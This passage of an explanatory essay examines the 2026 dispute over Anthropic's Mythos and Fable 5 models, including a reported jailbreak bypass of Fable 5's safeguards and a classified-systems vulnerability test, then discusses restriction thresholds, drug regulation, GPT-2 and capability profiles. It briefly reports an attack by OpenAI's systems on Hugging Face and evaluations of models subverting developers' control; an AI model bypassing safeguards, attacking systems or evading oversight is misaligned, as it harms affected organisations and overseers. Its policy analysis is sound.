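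Several outlets also reported that the systems were the NSA's, although Warner had said "our classified systems", which could mean the NSA's or the whole government's. TechSpot referred to "the Rudd testimony", although it was Warner who had spoken at the hearing. It also wrote that the claim, if true, would mean a commercial model had "autonomously" compromised secret systems. In the quoted remark, Warner didn't use that word or say how much people helped.

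Joshi tried to correct the impression on 21 June. He wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally, that the result "surely depends on" using Mythos with other tools in very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* then presented his inference as a fact about the test, stating that the testers had paired Mythos with "other defensive tools" in simulated conditions. Joshi had not said that the tools were defensive or that the conditions were simulated.

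Straight Arrow explained that nobody had hacked the NSA from outside, since the agency had been testing its own defences. This corrected the rumour of a breach but did not necessarily refute the claim about what Mythos could do. The article also said Warner's comments suggested that Mythos had accessed the classified systems far faster than a team of people could have.

The Associated Press published the more important correction on 23 June. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reported an unnamed US official's account of the test, which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run together through Project Glasswing. The official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

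Finding a vulnerability, or weak point, is only part of breaking into a system. An attacker also has to reach the system, make an exploit work there and get past any other defences. Warner's audience could reasonably have thought that Mythos had done all of this within hours.

Headlines became more careful after the report. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, explained the difference between finding and exploiting a weakness, and noted that the account came from a single unnamed official. iTnews, in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*, said it was unclear whether anyone could immediately exploit the flaws.

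The older version still appeared in some coverage, though. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) with a subheading that still said Mythos had broken in and attributed the words directly to the NSA chief. TechRadar gave Fadilpašić's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (2026) a restrained headline, but its summary said the US government had confirmed Mythos was "a true beast". In fact, the NSA had declined to comment, and one anonymous official had made the model sound less powerful than Warner had. These headlines aren't a random sample of the coverage.

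Warner probably overstated the result, but the evidence for that is weaker than the word "correction" implies. He named his source, while the official who contradicted the obvious reading of his remark was anonymous. The official said only that finding the vulnerabilities within hours didn't mean exploiting them within hours, not that Mythos had failed to exploit them. A reader who concludes that Mythos can find flaws but can't break into anything could be underestimating it. AP didn't specify which version of Mythos the agencies used, so the result may apply to Mythos Preview rather than the model Anthropic released on 9 June.

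Several outlets suggested that the test explained the order. TechSpot's full headline ended with "that would explain the ban", and Tom's Hardware said Rudd's reported remark appeared to supply the missing context. Both had little more than timing as evidence. Tom's Hardware gave the date of the test as 11 June, which was the date of Warner's hearing, and this made the test and the order look more closely connected. It also reported that Anthropic considered "the cited breach" a narrow jailbreak, but Anthropic had said that about the bypass of Fable 5 and declined to comment to AP on the classified test.

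No strong source shows that Warner's statement caused the order. In their accounts, officials refer to Amazon's warning and Anthropic's response. The NSA, which Rudd leads, also helped review the bypass, so the administration could have known about the classified test without hearing about it from Warner, a Democratic senator. The test may have made officials more willing to believe that a bypass of Fable 5 was serious, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

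### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that his department had decided "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Fable 5, the product with stronger safeguards against misuse, remained unavailable. This order of events fits better with officials worrying mainly about who could use the model's abilities than with them thinking the underlying model was too dangerous for anyone to use.

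The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers one known bypass and doesn't measure how often Fable 5 would resist a new one. The classifier also made Fable 5 less useful, because it blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted a similar loss, saying that nobody could stop the technique without making models worse at finding bugs.

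Lutnick gave a different kind of reason, saying the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Citing his letter to Anthropic, which Reuters had seen, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

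Fox Business found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic's account mentions no change to the underlying model, so the reversal isn't an admission that officials had overstated its abilities. The administration hadn't decided that such models were harmless. On the day it lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had also agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

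Some reporting of the reversal was also misleading. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the U.S. Government", by which he seems to have meant agreement among its agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that the government and Anthropic had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Researchers use "alignment" for whether an AI system pursues the goals people intend, so a reader could easily have thought that officials had found and corrected a fault in the model's aims.

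### Capability, safeguards and trust

Officials overstated what Fable 5 could do if they believed that other public models couldn't match Amazon's examples, since the available evidence suggests that they could. But the officials quoted in the press called the exposed ability dangerous, which is a weaker claim than calling it unique. The security specialists' letter described the government's justification as a "unique 'uplift'". Without the government's own analysis, it is unclear whether officials misjudged Fable 5's capabilities or knew that other models were similar and acted anyway.

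The safeguards had failed in at least one respect, since Anthropic agreed that the technique got past them and trained a classifier to block it. Moussouris wrote that helping defenders to find and fix flaws was "not a guardrail bypass", but she was objecting to what Anthropic had chosen to block. The two sides disagreed about how much the failure mattered. Sacks treated it as giving access to Mythos, while Anthropic treated it as giving access to something its classifiers blocked only as a precaution. More testing could have narrowed that disagreement, and Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of bypasses.

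Testing would have done less to settle the dispute about trust. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, adding, "They screwed us." Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quoted another official who blamed the company's response to the problem. A White House official told Politico that they had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. These complaints are about Anthropic's behavior and could be justified even if Fable 5 was no better than Kimi at finding flaws.

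The government and Anthropic had other reasons to distrust each other. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order. Relations were better with the NSA, where about six Anthropic engineers were working, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware cites.

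The government may also have had a motive unrelated to the bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which China could then try to copy. Semafor couldn't establish which organisation had gained access or how, and Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. Concern about Chinese access would fit the wording of Lutnick's letter. If the suspicion was correct, officials had a reason to restrict Mythos even if Amazon's findings were trivial, though that alone wouldn't justify withdrawing Fable 5.

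Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government had not published its order. The NSA's review and the results of the test on classified systems are also secret. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a list of weaknesses in classified systems would help attackers. There is less reason to keep the comparison of public models secret, since Anthropic says it involves known vulnerabilities and an exploit that all eight models could already write. An outside laboratory with a copy of Amazon's report could replicate that comparison, but none appears to have published a replication.

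## What each error costs

The order against Fable 5 kept the public from using the model for 19 days. That loss achieved nothing if officials had misjudged the danger, but if the danger was real, leaving the model available could have done far more harm. How much a reviewer's mistake matters depends on the decision it leads to and on how much harm or loss each outcome brings.

### When to restrict a system

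Suppose an official has to decide whether to restrict an AI system that may have a dangerous ability. Let *p* be the chance that it has the ability, *H* the harm of releasing it if it does, and *D* the cost of restricting it if it doesn't, such as lost work and delayed research. Releasing the system has an expected cost of *pH*, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

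*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*).

If *D* is 1 and *H* is 20, the official should restrict the system when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has reliable figures for *D* and *H*.

Now suppose the official gets *p* wrong, where the "true" chance is the one someone would reach by weighing all the available evidence correctly. An official who believes the chance is 2% when it is truly 10% releases the system, at an expected cost of 2.0. Restricting it would have cost 0.9, so the understatement costs an extra 1.1. An official who believes the chance is 10% when it is truly 1% restricts the system, at an expected cost of 0.99. Releasing it would have cost 0.2, so the overstatement costs an extra 0.79.

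| Official believes | True chance | Decision | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Release | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1% | Restrict | 0.79 |
| 4% | 6% | Release | 0.26 |
| 10% | 60% | Restrict | 0 |

An error causes a loss in this decision only when the official's belief and the true chance are on opposite sides of the threshold. The official in the bottom row is wrong by 50 percentage points and loses nothing, because 10% and 60% are both above the threshold, while the one who is wrong by two points loses something, because 4% and 6% are on opposite sides of it. When an error changes the decision, the extra loss is (*D* + *H*) multiplied by the distance between the true chance and the threshold, however far off the official's belief was. An error that is harmless here can still do damage in another decision, since someone who believes the chance is 10% when it is 60% will correctly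 restrict the system but may then spend far too little on guarding it.

With these numbers, one overstatement can do at most 1 unit of harm and one understatement up to 20. Overstatements can still do more harm in total if they are common enough. For example, an official who wrongly restricts 21 harmless systems, at 1 unit each, does more harm than one who releases a single dangerous system.

Officials can also misjudge *H*, which should include only the harm a restriction would prevent. Anthropic said eight other models could write the exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the harm with other models, *H* falls from 20 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%. An official who correctly puts the chance of a dangerous ability at 10% but forgets about the other models would restrict the system, at an extra cost of 0.7.

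The rule also assumes that restricting a dangerous system causes no loss, which is false for a model like Mythos 5. Defenders use it too, so restricting it takes away a good tool even when officials are right about what it can do. If the loss is *D* whether or not the system is dangerous, the threshold becomes *D* ÷ *H*. That hardly matters when *H* is 20 times *D* (5% instead of 4.8%), but when *H* is twice *D* the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

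A good test is valuable near the threshold. When *p* is 4.8%, releasing and restricting both have an expected loss of about 0.95, and a test that settled the question in time would eliminate that loss. When *p* is 0.1%, releasing has an expected loss of only 0.02, so even a perfect test has little value.

### When the claimed ability is a benefit

Many of the claims that reviewers have to judge are about useful abilities, such as detecting disease. Here overstatement causes the harm. A hospital that believes an inflated claim may rely on software that misses sepsis cases, while a hospital that wrongly dismisses a good product leaves its patients without warnings they could have had. If *q* is the chance that the product works, *A* the cost of adopting it if it doesn't, and *B* the benefit lost by rejecting it if it does, the hospital should adopt it when

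*q* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

A reviewer can't be safe by always assuming that a system can do more than the evidence shows, or by always assuming that it can do less. Assuming more is cautious if the ability is designing a pathogen, but reckless if it is reading a scan. The reverse is true of assuming less.

### The same trade-off in drug regulation

Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also have to choose between approving a drug that may not work and refusing one that may, and economists have tried to quantify both mistakes. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a standard trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what that chance should be for drugs against 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

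They assumed that half of the drugs entering trials work and that the rest only cause side effects. Using national health data, they put the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death counts as 1. They measured the harm of refusing a drug that works by the severity of the disease, based on how many people with it die or live with disability. They also counted harm during the trial, including the delay for everyone else if the drug works. The best standard was the one with the lowest expected harm to patients.

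| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Their cost figures also fit the rule for useful abilities. A regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if it has more than about a 9% chance of working, but should require a chance of nearly 60% for a prostate cancer drug.

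Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones for pancreatic cancer. A conventional trial with 1,150 patients in each group would pass two or three of the useless drugs and 85 of the effective ones. The trial that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, with its 27.9% standard, is slightly smaller and would pass 28 useless drugs and 99 effective ones. Patients would get 14 more effective drugs and about 25 more useless ones. That is worthwhile if missing an effective drug is ten times as bad as taking a useless one.

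The usual 2.5% was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, so one standard can't suit every disease. These results don't justify a judgment of the FDA as a whole, because a list of leading causes of death leaves out most mild conditions. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) is a later version of the analysis, published in an economics journal. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) likewise argues that the customary error rates in clinical trials generally are arbitrary and ignore how much harm each error does. The FDA has begun to allow some flexibility. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency's 2026 draft guidance permits some trials that aren't tied to the usual false-positive rate, if the agency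 and the company agree and the company justifies the design in other ways.

A looser standard would also change which drugs companies submit. A company with a useless drug can profit on average from a trial if the chance of passing by luck, multiplied by the revenue from approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. The revenue has to be more than 40 times the cost if that chance is 2.5%, but less than four times is enough if it is 27.9%. More companies would then gamble, and the assumption that half of all candidates work would become too generous. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) proposes setting the chance of passing at about a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the revenue, so that a company with a useless drug would expect to get back only a quarter of what it spent. Buyers of AI products probably face a similar problem, since accepting weak evidence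 rewards companies that have no better evidence to offer.

Drug regulators know roughly how often a trial of a given size will pass a useless drug or fail an effective one. But an official who reads that a model failed a test of dangerous abilities usually doesn't know how often that test misses an ability the model has.

### Blame for visible harm

Critics of drug regulators often argue that officials are too cautious because the public sees only one of their two errors. A patient harmed by an approved drug can complain to a newspaper, but a patient who dies for lack of a drug the agency refused may never have heard of it. Suppose officials take all the blame for *H* but only a tenth of the blame for *D*. Their personal threshold would be 0.1 ÷ 20.1, or about 0.5%, instead of 4.8%. They would restrict an AI system with a 2% chance of having a dangerous ability, even though the expected loss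 to society is 0.98 from restricting it and 0.4 from releasing it.

The argument is plausible, but the drug figures only partly support it. Montazerhodjat and Lo call agencies "understandably reluctant" to loosen their standards, because harmful drugs have reached the market under the current ones. But they didn't study officials' motives, and fear of blame doesn't explain why the standard was too lenient for diabetes and prostate cancer. They point out that medicine took its customary numbers from other industries, particularly manufacturing, so habit may explain as much as fear does.

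It is even less clear how blame affects officials who deal with AI. The harm from restriction was highly visible in June 2026 because people had already used Fable 5 and knew what they had lost. If the government had privately persuaded Anthropic never to release the model, there would have been no users to complain.

Developers have the opposite incentive. A company that delays a product bears much of the cost, while other people bear most of the harm if the product is dangerous. If the company bears all of *D* but only a tenth of *H*, its own threshold is 33%, and it would release systems that an official weighing everybody's interests would restrict. A developer and a regulator may therefore disagree about a release even when they agree completely about what the system can do.

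### Harm that nobody can undo

People who favour restriction often reply that we should be cautious in doubtful cases because some harm is irreversible. A government can lift a restriction, but nobody can undo a pandemic or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

This is a good argument for a low threshold, and the rule can already accommodate it. Irreversible harm makes *H* larger, and a restriction that officials can lift after a month of testing has a smaller *D* than a permanent one. If *D* for the month's delay is 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%. How the developer releases the model matters too. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a company can responsibly be much bolder with a model it keeps under its control than with one it publishes for anyone to download, because control gives it better options if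 something goes wrong.

If reviewers build the same caution into their account of what the system can do, it gets counted twice. Suppose a tester thinks the chance of a dangerous ability is 2% but reports 6% to be safe. An official who has already allowed for irreversible harm by setting *H* at 20 will then restrict the system, at an extra expected cost of 0.58, without knowing that the tester had raised the estimate. If the tester had reported 2%, anyone who wanted more caution could have argued openly for a higher *H*.

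Restrictions can also be hard to undo. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, calls policy "a ratchet" because governments rarely give back powers they have acquired. Clark, who worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has an interest in how governments regulate AI developers, but his point is fair. If a restriction described as temporary will probably last for years, *D* has to include those years. The short-lived controls of June 2026 are a partial counterexample.

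A very large *H* also makes the rule almost useless. If the harm is a million times the loss from restriction, the threshold is about one in a million, and no test could show that a powerful model's chance of having a dangerous ability is lower than that. Officials would have to restrict nearly every such model regardless of the evidence. Clark worries that people who think AI is very likely to destroy humanity will feel justified in almost any measure. They could answer that the stakes are that high, but then the argument is no longer about what a particular system can do, and they need to show that the measure they propose would reduce the danger.

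### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

A warning that seems exaggerated in hindsight can make people less willing to believe the next one. The most cited example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to publish in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

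OpenAI published a version 8% the size of the full model, MIT Technology Review reported, and in May adopted what it called a staged release. It published successively larger versions while outside researchers studied the full one, which came out in November. Opinion was divided from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that critics, including many academic researchers, called the fears overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

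OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement described the model's abilities fairly carefully. It said the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, did poorly on technical ones, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", but that phrase isn't in the announcement. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was mainly in judging how much harm would follow from abilities it had described more or less correctly.

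When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That was weak reassurance, since the public had only had the smaller versions. In a more informative survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. The full model would therefore have given anyone hoping to deceive readers little advantage over the version already available. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, so the concern about misuse had some basis.

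Clark, who had co-written the announcement, concluded five years later that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He also suspected that withholding the model had backfired, because other groups built and published copies partly to prove OpenAI wrong.

People have since used the episode to argue against caution. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI presents GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". When Anthropic released a public version of Mythos in 2026, Marcus accused it in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* of playing the media, and cited 2019 to show that "this routine is not even new". The comparison is a reasonable basis for distrusting a developer's unsupported warnings, especially since Anthropic's Dario Amodei also co-wrote the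 GPT-2 announcement, but a poor one for judging what Mythos can do. As The Decoder points out, Anthropic had thousands of software vulnerabilities as evidence this time.

Losing credibility can also be harmful, as measured by the rule. Suppose 2% of new systems have a dangerous ability, and a developer issues warnings for 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. A system that gets a warning then has about a 16% chance of being dangerous, well above the 4.8% threshold. If a few false alarms lead a legislator to believe that the developer issues warnings for 60% of harmless systems, the legislator will put that chance at only 3% and let the release go ahead. If the developer is actually as reliable as before, ignoring the warning adds about 2.3 to the expected loss, more than either of the original errors.

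Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, denies that the caution was a mistake. Nolan quotes him objecting to a standard under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Brundage also says that many security experts thanked OpenAI at the time. Mowshowitz agrees that no harm resulted, but calls this hindsight, since nobody knew in February 2019 what the full model would do once anyone could download it.

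Defenders of the GPT-2 delay are right that one unnecessary delay doesn't show bad judgement. An official who restricts systems exactly at the 4.8% threshold will restrict 20 harmless ones for every dangerous one. The delay itself also did little harm, as it lasted nine months and researchers had smaller versions in the meantime. But its defenders usually overlook the copies that other groups built and the later use of GPT-2 to dismiss warnings. OpenAI might have avoided some of these effects without releasing the model any sooner. Clark regrets that OpenAI had tested only one of the feared misuses, by comparing machine-written news articles with real ones, and had no experiment on impersonation.

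## How reviewers could obtain accurate capability profiles

A capability profile of GPT-2 would have made it obvious that OpenAI had tested only one of the misuses it feared. Most non-specialist reviewers can't produce a profile themselves, but they can ask for one and learn to notice what is missing from it.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, recommends checking a claim in three steps. The reviewer first decides whether the claim is about something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The reviewer then states the claim in full, and finally compares it with the evidence. A high score in arithmetic is good evidence that people can use a model as a calculator, but poor evidence that the model is intelligent.

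For the last step, the guide has five questions:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Do its results agree with an established standard?
- Does it measure the ability it is supposed to measure?
- Would the results hold in other settings?
- What effects will people's interpretation and use of the results have?

Salaudeen and colleagues apply these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three subjects. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, because GPQA has no engineering or medicine and no open-ended questions. Some developers have cited high scores as evidence of graduate-level reasoning in general, but the scores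 largely fail to support that claim. To support it, developers would need evidence from outside science, such as logic puzzles, and a comparison with real graduate exams.

Asking the fourth question would have exposed the problem with Workado's detector. Its 98.3% accuracy was measured on academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

The guide mainly addresses overstated claims, but reviewers can also use it to check denials. "Language models can't reason" is as broad a claim as "this model reasons like a graduate", and a single benchmark score is weak support for either. Salaudeen and colleagues offer an argument and a worked example, but they don't test whether officials who follow the steps judge AI more accurately. They also call their scoring of GPQA subjective. The steps take little more than careful reading, though deciding whether a benchmark measures the right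 thing usually requires someone who knows the field. The guide would shift some of that work to developers, who would have to explain which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses a system in an area like healthcare.

### Comparing the system with weaker models and with people

A reader who sees one impressive result with nothing to compare it to may assume that no other system could have achieved it. The easiest remedy is to give the same task to an older or weaker model, as Anthropic did with the examples in Amazon's report. If that model also succeeds, the new one adds little on that task. If it fails, a reviewer has grounds to reject the claim that nothing has changed.

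*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, has a good example of such a comparison. Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol the same security challenges on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra at least doubled the earlier model's success rate at every level below Elite. Reporting only the Elite results would hide this improvement, because neither model solved any of those challenges. The difficulty labels also predict the models' performance poorly, since both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and 30% of the medium ones, so a reviewer who saw only the hard result might overestimate its success on medium challenges.

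To find out how much a model helps people, testers have to measure how well people do without it, using ordinary tools such as a search engine and standard software. Comparing it with another model can't show this. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured this baseline and corrected specialists' overestimates of how much AI would help beginners, but it needed 153 participants and took a summer. Timing a handful of experts on the same task takes less effort but gives a much less precise answer. If nobody has done either, whoever writes the profile should say so, because readers will otherwise guess.

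### Reporting a range

A profile can give a range for each ability instead of one verdict. The lower bound is what the system has done under stated conditions, and it guards against overstatement by separating results from speculation. The upper bound is the most that a specialist who has weighed the evidence thinks the system could plausibly do. Including it discourages people from treating a failed test as proof of inability.

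Part of the upper bound is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model fails a task in 20 independent attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of 20 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)^20.

This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. The test therefore can't rule out a 10% success rate, at which someone who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The calculation allows only for bad luck. The tester must also judge how much the model might improve with better elicitation, for example by looking at which steps it failed and how much earlier models gained from new tools. Specialists may reasonably disagree, so the profile should give the reasons for the upper bound and label it as a judgement. The bound shouldn't include an extra safety margin, because an official may already have added one.

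Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported something like an upper bound on the model's hacking ability. It said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not "rule out" its Critical level. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level below Critical. A reporter who wrote that Astra had reached the Critical level would have presented an upper bound as a demonstrated result.

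### Conditions, dates and a last check

The same score can mean very different things under different test conditions, as when Project Zero raised a model's hacking score from 0.05 to 1.00. A profile should therefore record:

- the version of the model
- which safeguards were on
- the tools, time and number of attempts allowed
- the access and human help the system started with
- who designed the test

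Readers are less likely to overstate what the public product will do if they know that the model was tested with its safeguards off, and less likely to understate what it could do with tools if they know that it was tested without them. Recording these conditions takes almost no effort because testers already know them, although developers may consider some of them confidential.

Test conditions are most useful where a hurried reader will see them. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report from the UK's AI Security Institute, has two sentences, and the second is a warning that the safeguards were off and the results don't reflect public use. But the abstract doesn't mention that the simulated network had no active defenders or that a setup error gave the models extra access.

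Profiles also need dates. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models broke into it the first time the institute tested them. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". An official who relied on the April result in December would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

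A profile of hacking ability might reasonably expire after three months, while a profile of hospital software that rarely changes might last a year or more. Either profile should expire early if the developer releases a new version or changes the safeguards, or if somebody publishes a better way to elicit the ability. Repeating a test is often cheap, but a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between them, so testers will sometimes have to build a new one.

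Finally, a specialist should check the summary that officials and reporters will read, as well as the full report. The Federal Trade Commission's announcement about Workado misdescribed an accuracy figure that the agency's complaint had described correctly, and a specialist on a panel misquoted a survey of security officials. Anyone who knew the documents could have corrected either mistake in minutes.

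METR has shown how such a check can work. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report alongside an updated version, with an appendix explaining the differences. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed, and promised another review if the new wording materially changed its opinion. But when Anthropic's August report described a speed-up of just under two as "less than two", METR's objection came out after the report did. The specialist has to see the final wording, including the headline, before publication, and check whether each sentence would lead a reader to believe too much or too little.

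### Who could do the testing

Government institutes can get access that most outsiders can't. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that wasn't yet public, with its safeguards off. The institute built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Transformer reports that the government exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits to attract skilled staff. But it still needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. It has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models so far, so the results don't show how these models compare with Anthropic's or Google's.

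Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

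A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

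OpenAI's agreements limit what these assessors can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will see the report first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. It can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

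*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a further restriction on Apollo. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessments' actual scopes were very narrow and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce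 itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

These arrangements may not produce capability profiles. OpenAI's assessors are mostly studying propensities and safeguards, so a legislator might learn from them whether a model tends to deceive its developers, but not how well it can hack or design a pathogen. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic came closer to a capability profile.

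*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and testing the finished version could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluations and so has an interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound for risks inside AI companies. A hospital choosing software still needs a test of the version it will use.

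Legislatures could also employ technical staff to match claims to evidence, ask agencies for missing comparisons and check summaries before a vote. These staff wouldn't need to build anything like Zero Energy. The US Congress once had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. According to Transformer, a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved the reports.

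The office cost $22 million a year when it closed in the 1990s, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent about $48 million on lobbying last year, though not all of it on AI. Congress does have a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, and that team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Fellowships that place technologists in Congress are cheaper, but critics say too many have links to the technology industry.

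### The US testing framework

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Anthropic has since promised to give designated government partners early access to its models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the tests.

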